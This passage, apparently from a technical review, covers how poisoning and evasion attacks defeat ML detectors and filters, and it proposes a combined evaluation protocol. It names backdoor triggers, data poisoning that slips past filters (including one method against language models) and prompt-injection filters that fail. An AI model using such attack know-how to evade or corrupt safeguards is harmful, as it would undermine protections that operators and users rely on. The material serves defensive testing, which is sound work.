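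The class centres hardly moved in these experiments, as the calculation above would predict for 3% poison. Large shifts occurred in Steinhardt and colleagues' earlier experiments with 30% poison. Here, the poison distorted the other tests. A model that has learned from poisoned samples may fit them well, and a poisoned sample's nearest neighbours may be poisoned too. So replacing the mean with a more robust centre would not have been enough to fix these filters.

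A builder with some trusted data can avoid the circularity by fitting the filter to that data alone. Estimating a centre doesn't take many samples. With *m* trusted samples of many independent features, the sampling error is roughly *r*/√*m*, or 3% of the radius for 1,000 samples. This is about as large as the shift that 3% poison can cause, but in a random direction instead of one the attacker chose. Even a perfect centre doesn't solve the problem of the 512 features, and a fixed filter can still have a high FNR.

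### Fifteen published defences run again

Most newer defences target backdoors, which are triggered by a pattern in the input. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker. Few of the defences filter data before training, while nearly 60% examine or repair an already trained model.

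Abad and colleagues found that researchers often choose poisoning rates arbitrarily. Most use low rates, commonly 1% or 5%, and there is no agreed set of rates that would make papers comparable. They think this biases results in favour of the defences. That is probably true for many defences, but low rates aren't easier for every filter. In the spectral example above, 0.5% poison was harder to find than 5%, while a filter with a fixed quota has more trouble with 10%. A result at one rate is therefore weak evidence about higher or lower rates.

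The team then re-ran 15 defences with the default settings in their designers' code. They used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They combined these datasets with four networks, five backdoor attacks and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and ran the defences on unpoisoned data too. The study included over 3,000 experiments and took more than 170 days of computing.

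Three of the 15 defences look for poisoned samples in the training data. The table shows attack success averaged over the four poisoning rates. Attack success is the share of inputs carrying the attacker's pattern that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wants.

| Filter | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no attack (%) | CIFAR-100 attack success (%) | ImageNet accuracy, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
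| None | 79.9 | 74 | 69.4 |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 69.2 | 74 | Did not finish |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 37 | 70.9 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the averages leave out failed runs. Even so, the first two filters don't seem worth using on CIFAR-100. They lowered accuracy by about 11 points when the training data was clean, and they hardly reduced the attack's success when it was poisoned.

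Metasift's performance on CIFAR-100 did not predict its performance on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it halved the attack's success rate but left the model nearly useless. On ImageNet, it was the only defence in the study that worked, keeping accuracy at about 71% and attack success at or below 1.4% at every poisoning rate.

The 0.1% accuracy for Spectral Signatures on ImageNet is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. The same filter reached 14% to 16% on *poisoned* ImageNet data, so failed training runs seem a likelier explanation than the filter deleting too much data. Abad and colleagues concede that default settings probably made several defences perform worse than they could have.

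Defences other than filters also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Of the 13 defences with a CIFAR-100 result on unpoisoned data, 11 scored at least eight points below the undefended average. Most of the 183 papers don't discuss this case, although an operator whom nobody attacks would have a less accurate model after every retraining.

### Filters trained on altered images

A classifier trained on known poison avoids the circularity because its rule is fixed before it is applied to the data it cleans. It is weakest against poison unlike its training examples. Gupta and Passerone built twenty filters of this kind for the huge image collections that companies gather from the web to train general-purpose vision models. Each filter passes an image through ImageBind, a large pretrained network, and feeds the resulting numbers to a simple classifier.

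The researchers tested four types of classifier as filters: support vector machine, random forest, *k*-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. They used a pool of 500 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 500 that they had altered with PGD. They trained each filter on five different shares of the pool, from 10% to 50%, and tested it on the rest each time. The support vector machine made no mistakes at any training size, and *k*-nearest neighbours reached 96.7% accuracy when trained on only 100 images.

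Later, larger tests used 26,000 ImageNet pictures and two sets of face photographs, one with 10,000 images and the other with 140,000. Half of each set was altered. The support vector machine still did best on all three sets, although none of the filters had been trained on faces. This is decent evidence that the filter doesn't depend on the subject of the picture. The tests provide little evidence about other kinds of poison, because PGD produced the altered faces too. The alterations to the ImageNet pictures were also large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, the L∞ budget of 0.1 was more than six times the usual one for ImageNet.

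For other attacks, the researchers made small sets of 100 altered ImageNet pictures each. The filters did well on the FGSM set and less well on the Carlini-Wagner set, whose changes are typically much smaller. A hundred samples leave a lot of room for chance:

| Poisoned samples missed out of 100 | Measured FNR | 95% confidence interval for the true FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
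| 10 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 20 | 20% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

A filter that missed ten of the 100 poisoned samples could have a true FNR anywhere from 5% to 17%. At 17%, it could leave enough poison in the data for a targeted attack. With about 400 samples, the interval would be half as wide. With the 70,000 altered pictures in the larger face set, a measured FNR of 10% would be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. Whatever the sample size, these intervals apply only if future poison comes from the same attack with the same settings.

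These two small sets contain no clean images, so they can't be used to measure the false positive rate, and a filter that discarded every image would have scored 100% on both.

The perfect score in the first test also doesn't rule out false positives. At the smallest training size, the support vector machine was tested on about 450 ordinary photographs and discarded none, which is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.7%. DINOv2, one of the vision models that Gupta and Passerone discuss, drew on 1.2 billion candidate images from the web, and an FPR of 0.7% would remove about 8 million of them. Losing 8 million random images from a pool that size might not matter to the company, but a filter's mistakes are unlikely to be random.

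Gupta and Passerone measured detection but did not train a vision model on the altered pictures, so how much harm the pictures would do is also unclear. For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning method that survived all eleven data-level defences it was tested against.

### The legitimate samples that filters remove

Most of these filters flag unusual samples, but many unusual samples are not poison. A niche accounting program may resemble nothing else in a collection of benign files. The first few samples of a new malware family look unusual for the same reason.

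Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 clean benign files belong to a rare type, and distance from the centre follows a normal distribution for both groups, with the rare files two standard deviations further out on average. A filter that discards the furthest 5% removes about 4,380 of the 99,000 common files and 620 of the 1,000 rare ones. Its FPR is 5% overall, but 4.4% for common files and 62% for rare ones. The rare files that remain are also the least unusual of their type, so they are poor training examples for the detector.

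If a filter removes rare benign programs from the training data, the final detector may raise more false alarms on them. Suppose these programs make up 1% of benign files, and the detector's FPR rises from 1% to 20% on them but stays at 1% on the rest. The overall FPR rises only to 1.19%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation, while people who use the rare programs get twenty times as many false alarms as before. If the filter removes rare malware instead, the detector has a higher FNR on new families, the ones an antivirus company most needs to learn about.

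The 20% in this example is invented, and the size of the real effect depends on the data and the detector. The measurements described so far cover only part of that effect. Abad and colleagues' results on unpoisoned data include the harm from discarded samples but don't separate rare images from common ones. Bashari and colleagues measured a similar harm when they deleted the highest-scoring samples from calibration data.

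A tester could train one detector on clean data after filtering and another on the same data after deleting an equal number of samples at random. Both training sets would be the same size, so a difference in the detectors' errors on rare files would come from which samples the filter deleted.

The test set should not pass through the filter. If a builder cleans the whole pool before splitting it, the filter removes the same kinds of rare files from both the training and test sets. In the example above, rare files would shrink from 1% to 0.4% of the benign test data. Even if the detector still flagged 20% of the remaining rare files, the measured FPR would be 1.08% instead of 1.19%. It would probably be lower still, because the filter is likely to have deleted the files the detector handles worst.

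## Attack families that the evaluations leave out

A filter trained on known poison is weakest against unfamiliar poison, and a detector tested only on a few well-known attacks may likewise be weak against others. The table groups the evaluations from earlier sections and several new ones by attack family.

"Failed" means at least one system made many more errors under the attack than without it, and "held" means the attack did not work. "None found" means none of these evaluations ran such an attack, so they don't show how the detectors would do against it. A dash marks a family that doesn't apply to that kind of input. The last column names the detectors for which researchers published both an FNR under attack and an FPR.

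| Attack family | Image classifiers and detectors | Malware detectors | Spam filters and network monitors | Prompt-injection filters | Both error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded changes | Failed | Failed | Tested on features, not on real packets | – | Some image detectors |
| Geometric and colour changes | Classifiers failed; none found for detectors | – | – | – | None |
| Weather-like distortions | Classifiers failed; none found for detectors | – | – | – | None |
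| Generated or semantic changes | None found | None found | None found | Failed | None |
| Physical patches | Classifiers failed; none found for detectors | – | – | – | None |
| Changes that keep a program or message working | – | Failed | Held against a few preset edits | Failed | Malware |
| Query-only attacks | Classifiers tested as part of AutoAttack | Failed | None found | Failed | Malware |
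| Exhausting time or energy | Attacks exist; no error rates found | None found | None found | None found | None |
| Forcing false positives | None found | Failed | Failed, through poisoning | None found | Malware |
| Several input types at once | Attacks exist; no error rates found | None found | None found | None found | None |
| Poisoning combined with evasion | Failed | Failed | None found | None found | None |

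"Malware" appears in the last column because Kozák and Jureček altered both benign and malicious programs. The published false positive rate for image detectors comes from unaltered pictures.

The one "held" result is weak evidence of robustness. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a teaching study, trained a small language model to recognise spam text messages. On ordinary test messages, the model missed 5 of 71 spam messages (7.0%) and flagged 2 of 487 legitimate ones (0.4%). It still caught all of the few spam messages that the researchers altered by swapping characters, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase. But they chose these edits in advance instead of searching for ones that would fool the model. Searching made a large difference in their experiment with handwritten digits, where a classifier kept 60% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack but only 32% under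 the multi-step PGD attack at the same budget.

### What the published counts cover

Abad and colleagues counted the attacks used in 183 papers on backdoor defences. Most papers used between one and five. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blend, date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. Only nine papers reported how easy the attack was to notice. Over 73% of the defences used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet.

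At security conferences, about 80% of papers reported the attack's success rate, but only about 39% reported accuracy on clean inputs. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but in their own count, 55% did so at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

The evidence about evasion defences is weaker because it consists of remarks about which attacks are customary. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) names PGD and Carlini-Wagner as the two standard attacks for white-box tests. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still calls PGD the standard benchmark.

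The defence in *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) fits this description. It combines nine image classifiers, four trained on FGSM images and four on PGD images. Meymani and Razavi-Far tested it with FGSM and several versions of PGD, including one adapted to the whole system, and stated that they did not consider poisoning. Every attack came from the two families used in training, so the test can't show how the defence handles other kinds. Together, these sources make it likely that norm-bounded attacks dominate evaluations, but they don't show what share of papers leave out rotations or patches.

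### Attacks that use up time

An energy-latency attack makes a model do more computation than usual. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker only needs to be able to submit inputs, and researchers have built such attacks for many vision and language tasks. The possible harm depends on the model. A language model performs more operations on text that it splits into more pieces, while a simple image classifier performs the same number on every picture.

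Attacks that overload a detector can change its error rates without changing any of its scores. Suppose a mail scanner has ten processors, an ordinary message takes 0.05 seconds to scan, and 100 messages arrive every second. Scanning them takes half of the available processor time. An attacker then sends five messages a second that each take two seconds to scan. The scanner now needs 15 seconds of processor time every second but has only ten, so if it skips messages at random, it skips a third of them.

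The operator has to choose whether the scanner lets skipped messages through, which raises an FNR of 10% to 40%, or blocks them, which raises an FPR of 1% to 34%. A tester who runs the same detector on stored messages with no time limit will still measure 10% and 1%.

Stopping each scan after 0.2 seconds would solve the capacity problem, because the attacker's messages would then use only one second of processor time per second. But if the system lets through messages it hasn't finished scanning, an attacker could evade the scanner by making a harmful message slow to scan.

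### Patches in front of a camera

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker prints and places in a camera's view, such as a sticker on a road sign. Vassilev and colleagues mention cases in which altered inputs made classifiers read stop signs as speed limit signs, sent self-driving cars into the oncoming lane and caused people wearing glasses to be misidentified. They give no error rates for these cases.

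A patch covers a small area of an image but can change the pixels there a lot. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers about 2.4% of the picture. If it changes each of its 75 colour values by 0.5, the change is about 16 times the usual budget in L∞, nearly nine times in L2 and about three times in L1. A classifier could do well on all three of the usual tests and still be untested against patches.

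In physical tests, it is also unclear what counts as one input. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and a camera takes many pictures as it approaches. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 90% of pictures, and a car takes 20 pictures and needs to recognise the sign in only one. The car misses the sign 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if the failures are independent, but 90% of the time if the patch either works or fails for the whole approach. Real failures probably lie between these extremes, so the rate per picture is a poor predictor of the rate per approach.

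Measuring the false positive rate also requires physical test data. Many real signs carry stickers and graffiti, and a detector that flagged all of them would appear to have no false positives if the benign test images showed only clean signs.

### Several kinds of input at once

Many newer models take pictures and text together, and the text could reveal what an altered picture hides. Vassilev and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether this makes the models more robust. Some studies found that such models resist attacks better, but others found that altering one kind of input was enough to mislead them, and training on clean data alone did not seem to make them more robust. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack all the inputs together. NIST's taxonomy lists testing these models against evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as an open challenge.

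Testing attacks on each input separately can greatly understate how often an attack on several inputs succeeds. For example, a phishing detector might check a page's picture and its text, and flag the page if either check finds something wrong. Suppose each check misses 20% of phishing pages normally and 90% when attacked, and the two make their mistakes independently. Attacking only the picture or only the text then gets 18% of pages through (0.9 × 0.2), while attacking both gets 81% through (0.9 × 0.9).

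The number of tests also grows quickly when attacks on different inputs can be combined. With three input types and five attacks for each, there are 15 attacks on a single input, but 215 once combinations are included. This growth also makes adversarial training require much more computation. Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences built against changes to one input are unlikely to withstand simultaneous attacks on several.

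### A malware classifier and a drift detector

Attackers often face more than one program, even when there is only one kind of input. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues observe in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the vast majority of research on adversarial examples studies neural networks on their own. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that AI security research also studies models on their own, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

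In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested a system that combines a classifier with a drift detector. The classifier labels each new file, and the drift detector looks for files unlike the training data because the classifier is more likely to mislabel them. Each month, an analyst inspects the 500 most unusual files and blocks any malware among them. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it benign and it is not among those 500.

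The researchers used one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. Their attacker knew 10% of the training files and used them to build a substitute model, then looked for one change that would work on all malware. The change could only add to a file's features, since removing something might break the program. For Windows, only 17 of 2,381 features could change safely. For Android, they assumed an attacker could add any of 16,978 features. They altered lists of features rather than working programs, so the results may overstate what an attacker could do to real files.

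Against the classifier alone, the attack with a substitute classifier got 77.7% of Windows malware labelled benign using the smallest change and up to 100% using larger ones. For Android, success rose from 72.1% with 50 added features to 98.9% with 500.

The results against both parts depended on how the drift detector measures "unusual". The researchers tried two designs:

- CADE compresses each file's features into a few numbers with an autoencoder, a network that also learns to rebuild the features from those numbers. It then compares the file's distance from the centre of each class with the typical distance in that class, and ranks the file as drifted if it fits neither class.
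- Transcendent looks at the boundary between the two classes. Files near the boundary rank as drifted, and files far from it rank as typical.

In a one-dimensional example, the benign centre is at 0, the boundary is at 5 and typical malware is at 10. If a malicious file is moved to 4, the classifier classifies it as benign, but it is still close to the boundary and unusually far from the benign centre. Moving it to 0 makes it look like an ordinary benign file. Moving it to −8 takes it so far past the benign files that CADE ranks it as drifted, while Transcendent ranks it as very typical.

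In the experiments, making an already large change larger could make the attack less successful against the classifier and CADE together. Large changes designed to fool a classifier worked better against Transcendent with the same kind of autoencoder than large changes designed to move files towards the benign centre.

The fall in success against CADE should not reassure a defender much. A higher limit still allows every smaller change, so an attacker who searched well would do at least as well under it. The researchers aimed each change at either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, never both. An attack aimed at the whole system might well do better, for the same reason that adaptive attacks beat the image detectors of 2017.

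Yang, Lie and Papernot report the attack's success but no false positive rate. The analyst always inspects 500 files, so each false alarm from the drift detector wastes a place on the list. If the list were random, about 300 of the 500 Windows files and 450 of the 500 Android files would be benign. Attackers could also exploit the list's fixed length, which the study did not test. If they uploaded 250 harmless but very strange files, the analyst would have only half the list left for everything else.

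### Why separate tests miss backdoors

In the same study, the researchers also added their change to benign programs, which they put in the training data with correct labels. The change then served as a backdoor trigger that the attacker must later add to the malware too. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

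Let *f* be the clean detector, *f′* the poisoned one, *x* a malicious file and *t* the trigger, with 1 meaning malicious. A pure backdoor gives:

- *f*(*x*) = 1, the ordinary test
- *f*(*x* + *t*) = 1, the evasion test on a clean detector
- *f′*(*x*) = 1, the poisoning test with unaltered files
- *f′*(*x* + *t*) = 0, the attack

Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of malware, 11% when the trigger is added, and 10.2% after poisoning. A tester who measures only these three rates sees no problem. Adding the two increases to the normal rate gives an estimate of about 11.2% for the trigger and poisoning together, but the true figure could be 95%.

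The trigger in the Toronto experiments was less well hidden, because it already fooled a clean classifier much of the time. This lets us see what poisoning added. The table shows the share of malware that the classifier labelled benign for the smallest changes the researchers tried. They added 1,000 poisoned files to the Windows training data and 4,000 to the Android data, or roughly 3% and 5% of the total, assuming the classes were the same size.

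| Data | Substitute model that the attacker used | Clean classifier (%) | Poisoned classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Classifier | 77.7 | 85.5 |
| Windows | Large autoencoder | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Windows | Small autoencoder | 78.5 | 73.7 |
| Android | Classifier | 72.1 | 87.8 |
| Android | Large autoencoder | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| Android | Small autoencoder | 72.2 | 87.3 |

Poisoning raised the attack success rate by about 15 points on the Android data. On the Windows data the gain was smaller, and in one case the rate fell by almost five points. With the largest change on the Windows data, the attack based on a substitute classifier already succeeded every time, so poisoning could not raise its success rate.

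More poison sometimes made it harder to evade the classifier and drift detector together. The researchers attribute this to the way the autoencoder has to reconstruct every training file. They argue that it has little room near the benign centre to keep many poisoned files distinct, so it places files with the trigger further out. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. Between the smallest and largest doses of poison, the average distance from the benign centre grew in seven of twelve comparisons and shrank in the other five, including all three for the large Windows autoencoder.

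### Reasons for leaving attacks out

The computing time and labour required make broad testing difficult. Each of the 2,798 runs that Abad and colleagues completed took about an hour and a half of computing, and physical tests also need printing, cameras and people. But these limits are a better reason to choose attacks carefully than to test only one family. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a shorter table of more varied attacks, each tuned to the defence. A tester with time for only ten attacks would usually learn more by choosing them from ten families than by running ten versions of PGD.

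An attacker can't add a file section or a word in small steps that follow a gradient, as they can when changing a pixel. The standard tools are therefore inconvenient for testing such changes, but testing is still possible. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of computing gradients. Square Attack searches in a similar way on images, and AutoDojo has a language model rewrite injected text. These searches may need more attempts, so a failed one is weaker evidence that a detector is robust.

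Results are hard to compare without an agreed budget, and there is no obvious way to equate a sticker covering 2% of a sign, 50 extra app features and a rewritten paragraph. A tester can still report error rates at several strengths for each family. One strength isn't enough, because a smaller change was more successful against CADE than the largest one tried.

The remaining reason for leaving out some attacks is that they are unrealistic, and critics of the field have a good case on this point. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that defence papers had mostly studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. Nicholas Carlini's slides *2021 attacks that matter* (2021) list ways malware differs from the usual research setting, including that attackers can hardly query the detector and that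 limits on the norm of a change don't matter.

The argument is strongest for gradient attacks on network monitors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider normally can't see a monitor's gradients or query it. It adds that, because the features of network traffic constrain one another, many changes that seem possible in theory would not correspond to real traffic. The paper also cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. An operator who wants to estimate everyday losses can reasonably leave out white-box PGD on traffic features and instead test simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

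That reasoning doesn't apply to every detector. Anyone can study a filter whose parameters are public, and attackers often don't need the parameters. In the Toronto experiments, 10% of the training data was enough to fool the hidden classifier at least 71% of the time. A lack of known cases doesn't prove much either, because an operator may never notice a successful attack.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against "dynamic" systems, whose models keep changing. Traffic altered to evade last month's model may fail against this month's. But retraining on new traffic also gives attackers regular chances to poison the model, as the chaff attack on the Abilene monitor showed.

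What real attackers do is also a reason to add tests. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that attackers cropped, masked and blurred images to get past a commercial phishing-page detector. These changes are easy to test, but the table has no result for any image detector against them.

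## An evaluation protocol for evasion and poisoning together

Published guidance on testing machine-learning defences usually covers either evasion or poisoning, not both. The protocol below runs evasion attacks on detectors trained on clean data and on detectors trained on poisoned data, because a backdoor causes errors only when a poisoned detector receives an altered input. Steps marked "synthesis" combine findings from separate studies and are not an accepted standard.

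| Step | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and access | Nobody can test a claim that names no attacker | Published guidance |
| 2. Secure a trusted test set | Attackers can distort both rates through the test data | Published proposal for harmful samples, synthesis for benign ones |
| 3. Set the threshold by the deployed procedure, on data the attacker may have touched | A threshold reset on clean data can hide the damage | Synthesis |
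| 4. Choose varied attack families and withhold some from the designers | Designers fit a defence to the attacks they know | Published guidance |
| 5. Add an adaptive attack | Standard attacks often fail for reasons an attacker can get around | Published guidance |
| 6. Poison in both directions at several rates, including zero | Small and large doses do different kinds of damage | Synthesis |
| 7. Report both error rates at the deployed threshold, overall and per target | Overall rates hardly move when an attacker picks a few targets | Synthesis, using a published worst-case calculation |

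### Describing the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats the threat model, a description of the attacker, as part of the defence, because without one nobody can show that a claim is false. "This scanner is robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the scanner misses at most 15% of malware when the attacker can append data to a file and supplies no more than 1% of the training files. Critics then have to keep within the same limits. An attack that succeeds by supplying 5% of the training files would be useful to know about, but it wouldn't refute the claim.

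The tester should include both malicious programs that pass as benign and benign programs flagged as malicious, or explain why one of these errors doesn't matter. This departs from the guidance on the attacker's goal in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. That paper suggests that defenders of malware detectors may care only about the first error, which is reasonable where nobody gains from false alarms. But a firm could gain if a detector blocked its rival's software, and the experiments with TikTok and Kaspersky's scanner showed that poisoning can cause this.

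For knowledge and access, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, offer a more exact description than "white-box" or "black-box". Their FAIL model takes its name from four dimensions, each with questions for the tester:

| Dimension | Questions | Example for a malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features can the attacker see, and with what values? | Knows the system calls it checks, but not its secret reputation scores |
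| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the type of model, the training method and the parameters? | Knows that it uses boosted trees, but not their parameters |
| Instances | How much of the training data does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good substitute? | Has a tenth of the files |
| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects? | Can append data, but can't remove the code that does the harm |

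Older labels such as "black-box" cover very different attackers. Suciu and colleagues point to two studies with that label, one with an attacker who knew every feature and one with an attacker who saw only the raw data. Security companies often keep features secret and use well-known algorithms, so varying only the attacker's knowledge of the algorithm may be a poor test of their products. When Suciu and colleagues limited an existing evasion attack along all four dimensions, it worked less well than earlier research had suggested. Operators can learn from testing against both a realistic attacker and one who knows everything, as long as they report the two results separately.

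For poisoning, the description should also state the largest share of the training and calibration data that the attacker could supply, who labels those samples, and whether outsiders can delete data as well as add it.

A defender may keep some things secret, but according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions. A secret list of features probably fails the first, because replacing it could mean redesigning the detector.

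### Trusted test data and the deployed threshold

The tester has to set aside the trusted test set before anyone pools, filters or splits the other data. Label checks can't catch benign adversarial examples, so the tester has to know where each sample came from, for instance by getting benign programs directly from their publishers and malware from confirmed incidents. If that is impossible, the tester can use the bounds for contaminated test data to report a range of rates, but can't report one exact rate.

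Trusted samples also go out of date. A detector could have an FPR of 0.1% on last year's programs and 1% on this year's without any attack, so the set needs regular additions. Measuring the FPR separately on old and new samples shows whether a change comes from the detector or from the software people now use.

Next, the tester sets the threshold as the operator would. If the operator calibrates on a pool that includes public uploads, the tester calibrates on a similar pool with the attacker's samples in it. If the operator keeps an old threshold after retraining, the tester keeps it too. The tester uses trusted data only to measure the two error rates.

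Measuring the error rates again after resetting the threshold on separate trusted data helps to find the cause of any damage. The invented detector from earlier had an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 25%. When the attacker supplied 0.5% of its calibration data, the rates became 0.5% and 33.5%. If resetting the threshold restores the original rates, the damage came from calibration. If the FPR returns to 1% but the FNR stays well above 25%, the training data have probably changed how the detector ranks inputs. The rates to publish are still those at the deployed threshold, because users experience those.

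### Choosing the attacks

The tester starts from the table in the previous section, picks attack families that are possible for the input, and asks someone other than the designers to choose at least one family the designers haven't seen. Each later test needs a new withheld family, because the designers will have learned from the last one.

Each family should alter both harmful and benign test samples, so that it can raise either error rate. If the poison plants a trigger, that trigger should count as one of the families. Running every family on clean and poisoned detectors covers all four combinations of training data and input, including the one in which backdoors work.

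Running standard attacks at their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against older defences. The tester has to work out what could defeat this particular detector and then try it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 only because they wanted to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, since later papers cited their work to justify easy tests.

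Random changes can't replace a search either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calculates that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

### Choosing the poison

The protocol should include one poisoning attack designed to cause false alarms and another designed to cause misses. The poisoning rates need to cover a wide range, because the targeted attack on TikTok needed only 0.015% of the training data, while the untargeted attack in the same study did only modest damage at 1%. A test that starts at 10% would miss the targeted threat.

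Detectors trained without poison are the baseline. They show how much error rates vary between training runs and how many errors the defence causes when nobody attacks.

The tester should leave the operator's data filters on during these runs. Suciu and colleagues explain why one well-known filter, Reject on Negative Impact, has trouble with targeted poison. The filter trains the detector with and without each suspicious sample and discards samples that noticeably lower the detector's performance. Poisoned samples that each do little harm can pass this check and together change the verdict on a target. The researchers tried a version that checks only the verdict on the target, but a defender has to know the target to use it, and the same kind of poison may still get past it.

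### Average and worst-case results

As the UA2 scores for image classifiers showed, an average over attacks understates the risk, because an attacker will use whichever one works. Reporting the worst single attack is better but can still understate it. Suppose three attack families each defeat the detector on 10% of the samples. The share of samples on which at least one family succeeds is 10% if all three succeed on the same samples, about 27% if their successes are independent, and 30% if they succeed on entirely different samples. The average and the worst single family are both 10% in every case. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme example in which each of *n* attacks works on a different one of *n* samples. The error rate under each attack is then 1/*n*, but an attacker who tries them all succeeds on every sample.

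Goodfellow's attack bundling method runs every attack on every sample and counts an error if any attack works. The resulting error rate is still only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. For randomised detectors, Goodfellow suggests running each altered sample through the detector several times and choosing the one that does best on average.

Poisoning complicates the calculation. An attacker can use a different alteration for every file but has to commit to one set of poisoned samples before each training run, and can't choose the random seed (the starting number for the random choices made in training). The worst-case FNR is therefore

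max over poisoning settings [ average over seeds ( share of harmful samples that at least one attack gets past the detector ) ].

The worst-case FPR has the same form, but counts benign samples that at least one attack causes the detector to flag. The two rates may be highest under different poisoning settings, so a report shouldn't present both maxima as the performance of a single detector.

Bundling assumes the attacker can try several attacks and keep the best. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do this in private, but one who has only one attempt, or whose account the operator will block after a few failures, may not be able to. In that case, the tester can report the best attack the attacker could have chosen in advance.

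The results for chosen targets belong in a separate column. Suciu and colleagues measure side effects with the Performance Drop Ratio, the poisoned detector's performance divided by the clean detector's. In the Windows experiments of Yang, Wang and colleagues, the ratio for the average F1 score never fell below 0.998, although the attack could cause most of its targets to be misclassified. The ratio can also understate general damage. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the ratio is 0.99, but the number of errors has doubled.

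### One design with numbers

Suppose a company wants to test a malware detector that it retrains every month on 100,000 files. It tries two directions of poisoning at rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or 10 to 5,000 poisoned files. Using five random seeds for each setting requires 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 models. Five clean runs bring the total to 45.

Running six attack families against each of the 45 models takes 270 attack runs. If each run alters 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign test files, the company has to produce 540,000 altered files. An adaptive attack that an expert re-tunes for every model would add 45 runs.

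The number of trusted samples depends on what the company wants to claim:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trusted samples needed |
|---|---|
| FPR below 0.1%, after seeing no false alarms | about 3,000 benign |
| FPR below 0.1%, after seeing one false alarm | about 4,750 benign |
| FPR of 1%, to within 0.2 points | about 9,500 benign |
| FPR of 0.1%, to within 0.02 points | about 96,000 benign |
| FNR of 10%, to within 2 points | about 860 harmful |

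The first row uses the FPR above which 3,000 correct verdicts in a row would be unlikely. At an FPR of 0.1%, the chance of such a run is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rows that estimate a rate use *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*², where *p* is the rate and *m* is the margin.

Planning for only 3,000 samples is risky even for a good detector. If its true FPR is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in the test. The company would usually have to collect more samples before it could show that the detector meets the limit.

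These samples also have to represent the files that users scan. Three thousand components from one Windows installation provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated programs.

Five seeds are too few to detect small differences reliably. Suppose detection rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, roughly as they did for the Android detector of Lan and colleagues at an FPR of 1%. Comparing five poisoned models with five clean ones then gives a margin of error of about ±0.7 points, so the company couldn't reliably detect a rise of 0.2 points in the FNR. With a standard deviation of 6 points, which is typical of the same detector at an FPR of 0.1%, the margin of error is nearly ±9 points.

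The limits are even wider for a single target. If the target gets the wrong verdict with all five seeds, the company can be 95% confident only that the attack works in more than 55% of training runs. If the target never gets the wrong verdict, the attack might still work in up to 45% of runs.

Picking the worst result slightly overstates the FNR. Suppose all eight poisoning settings had the same true FNR and the measured FNR varied by 0.5 points across seeds. The highest of the eight averages would exceed the true rate by about 0.3 points by chance. Training five more models at the worst setting and reporting only their results would remove this bias.

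### Auto-ART and Paracha's matrix

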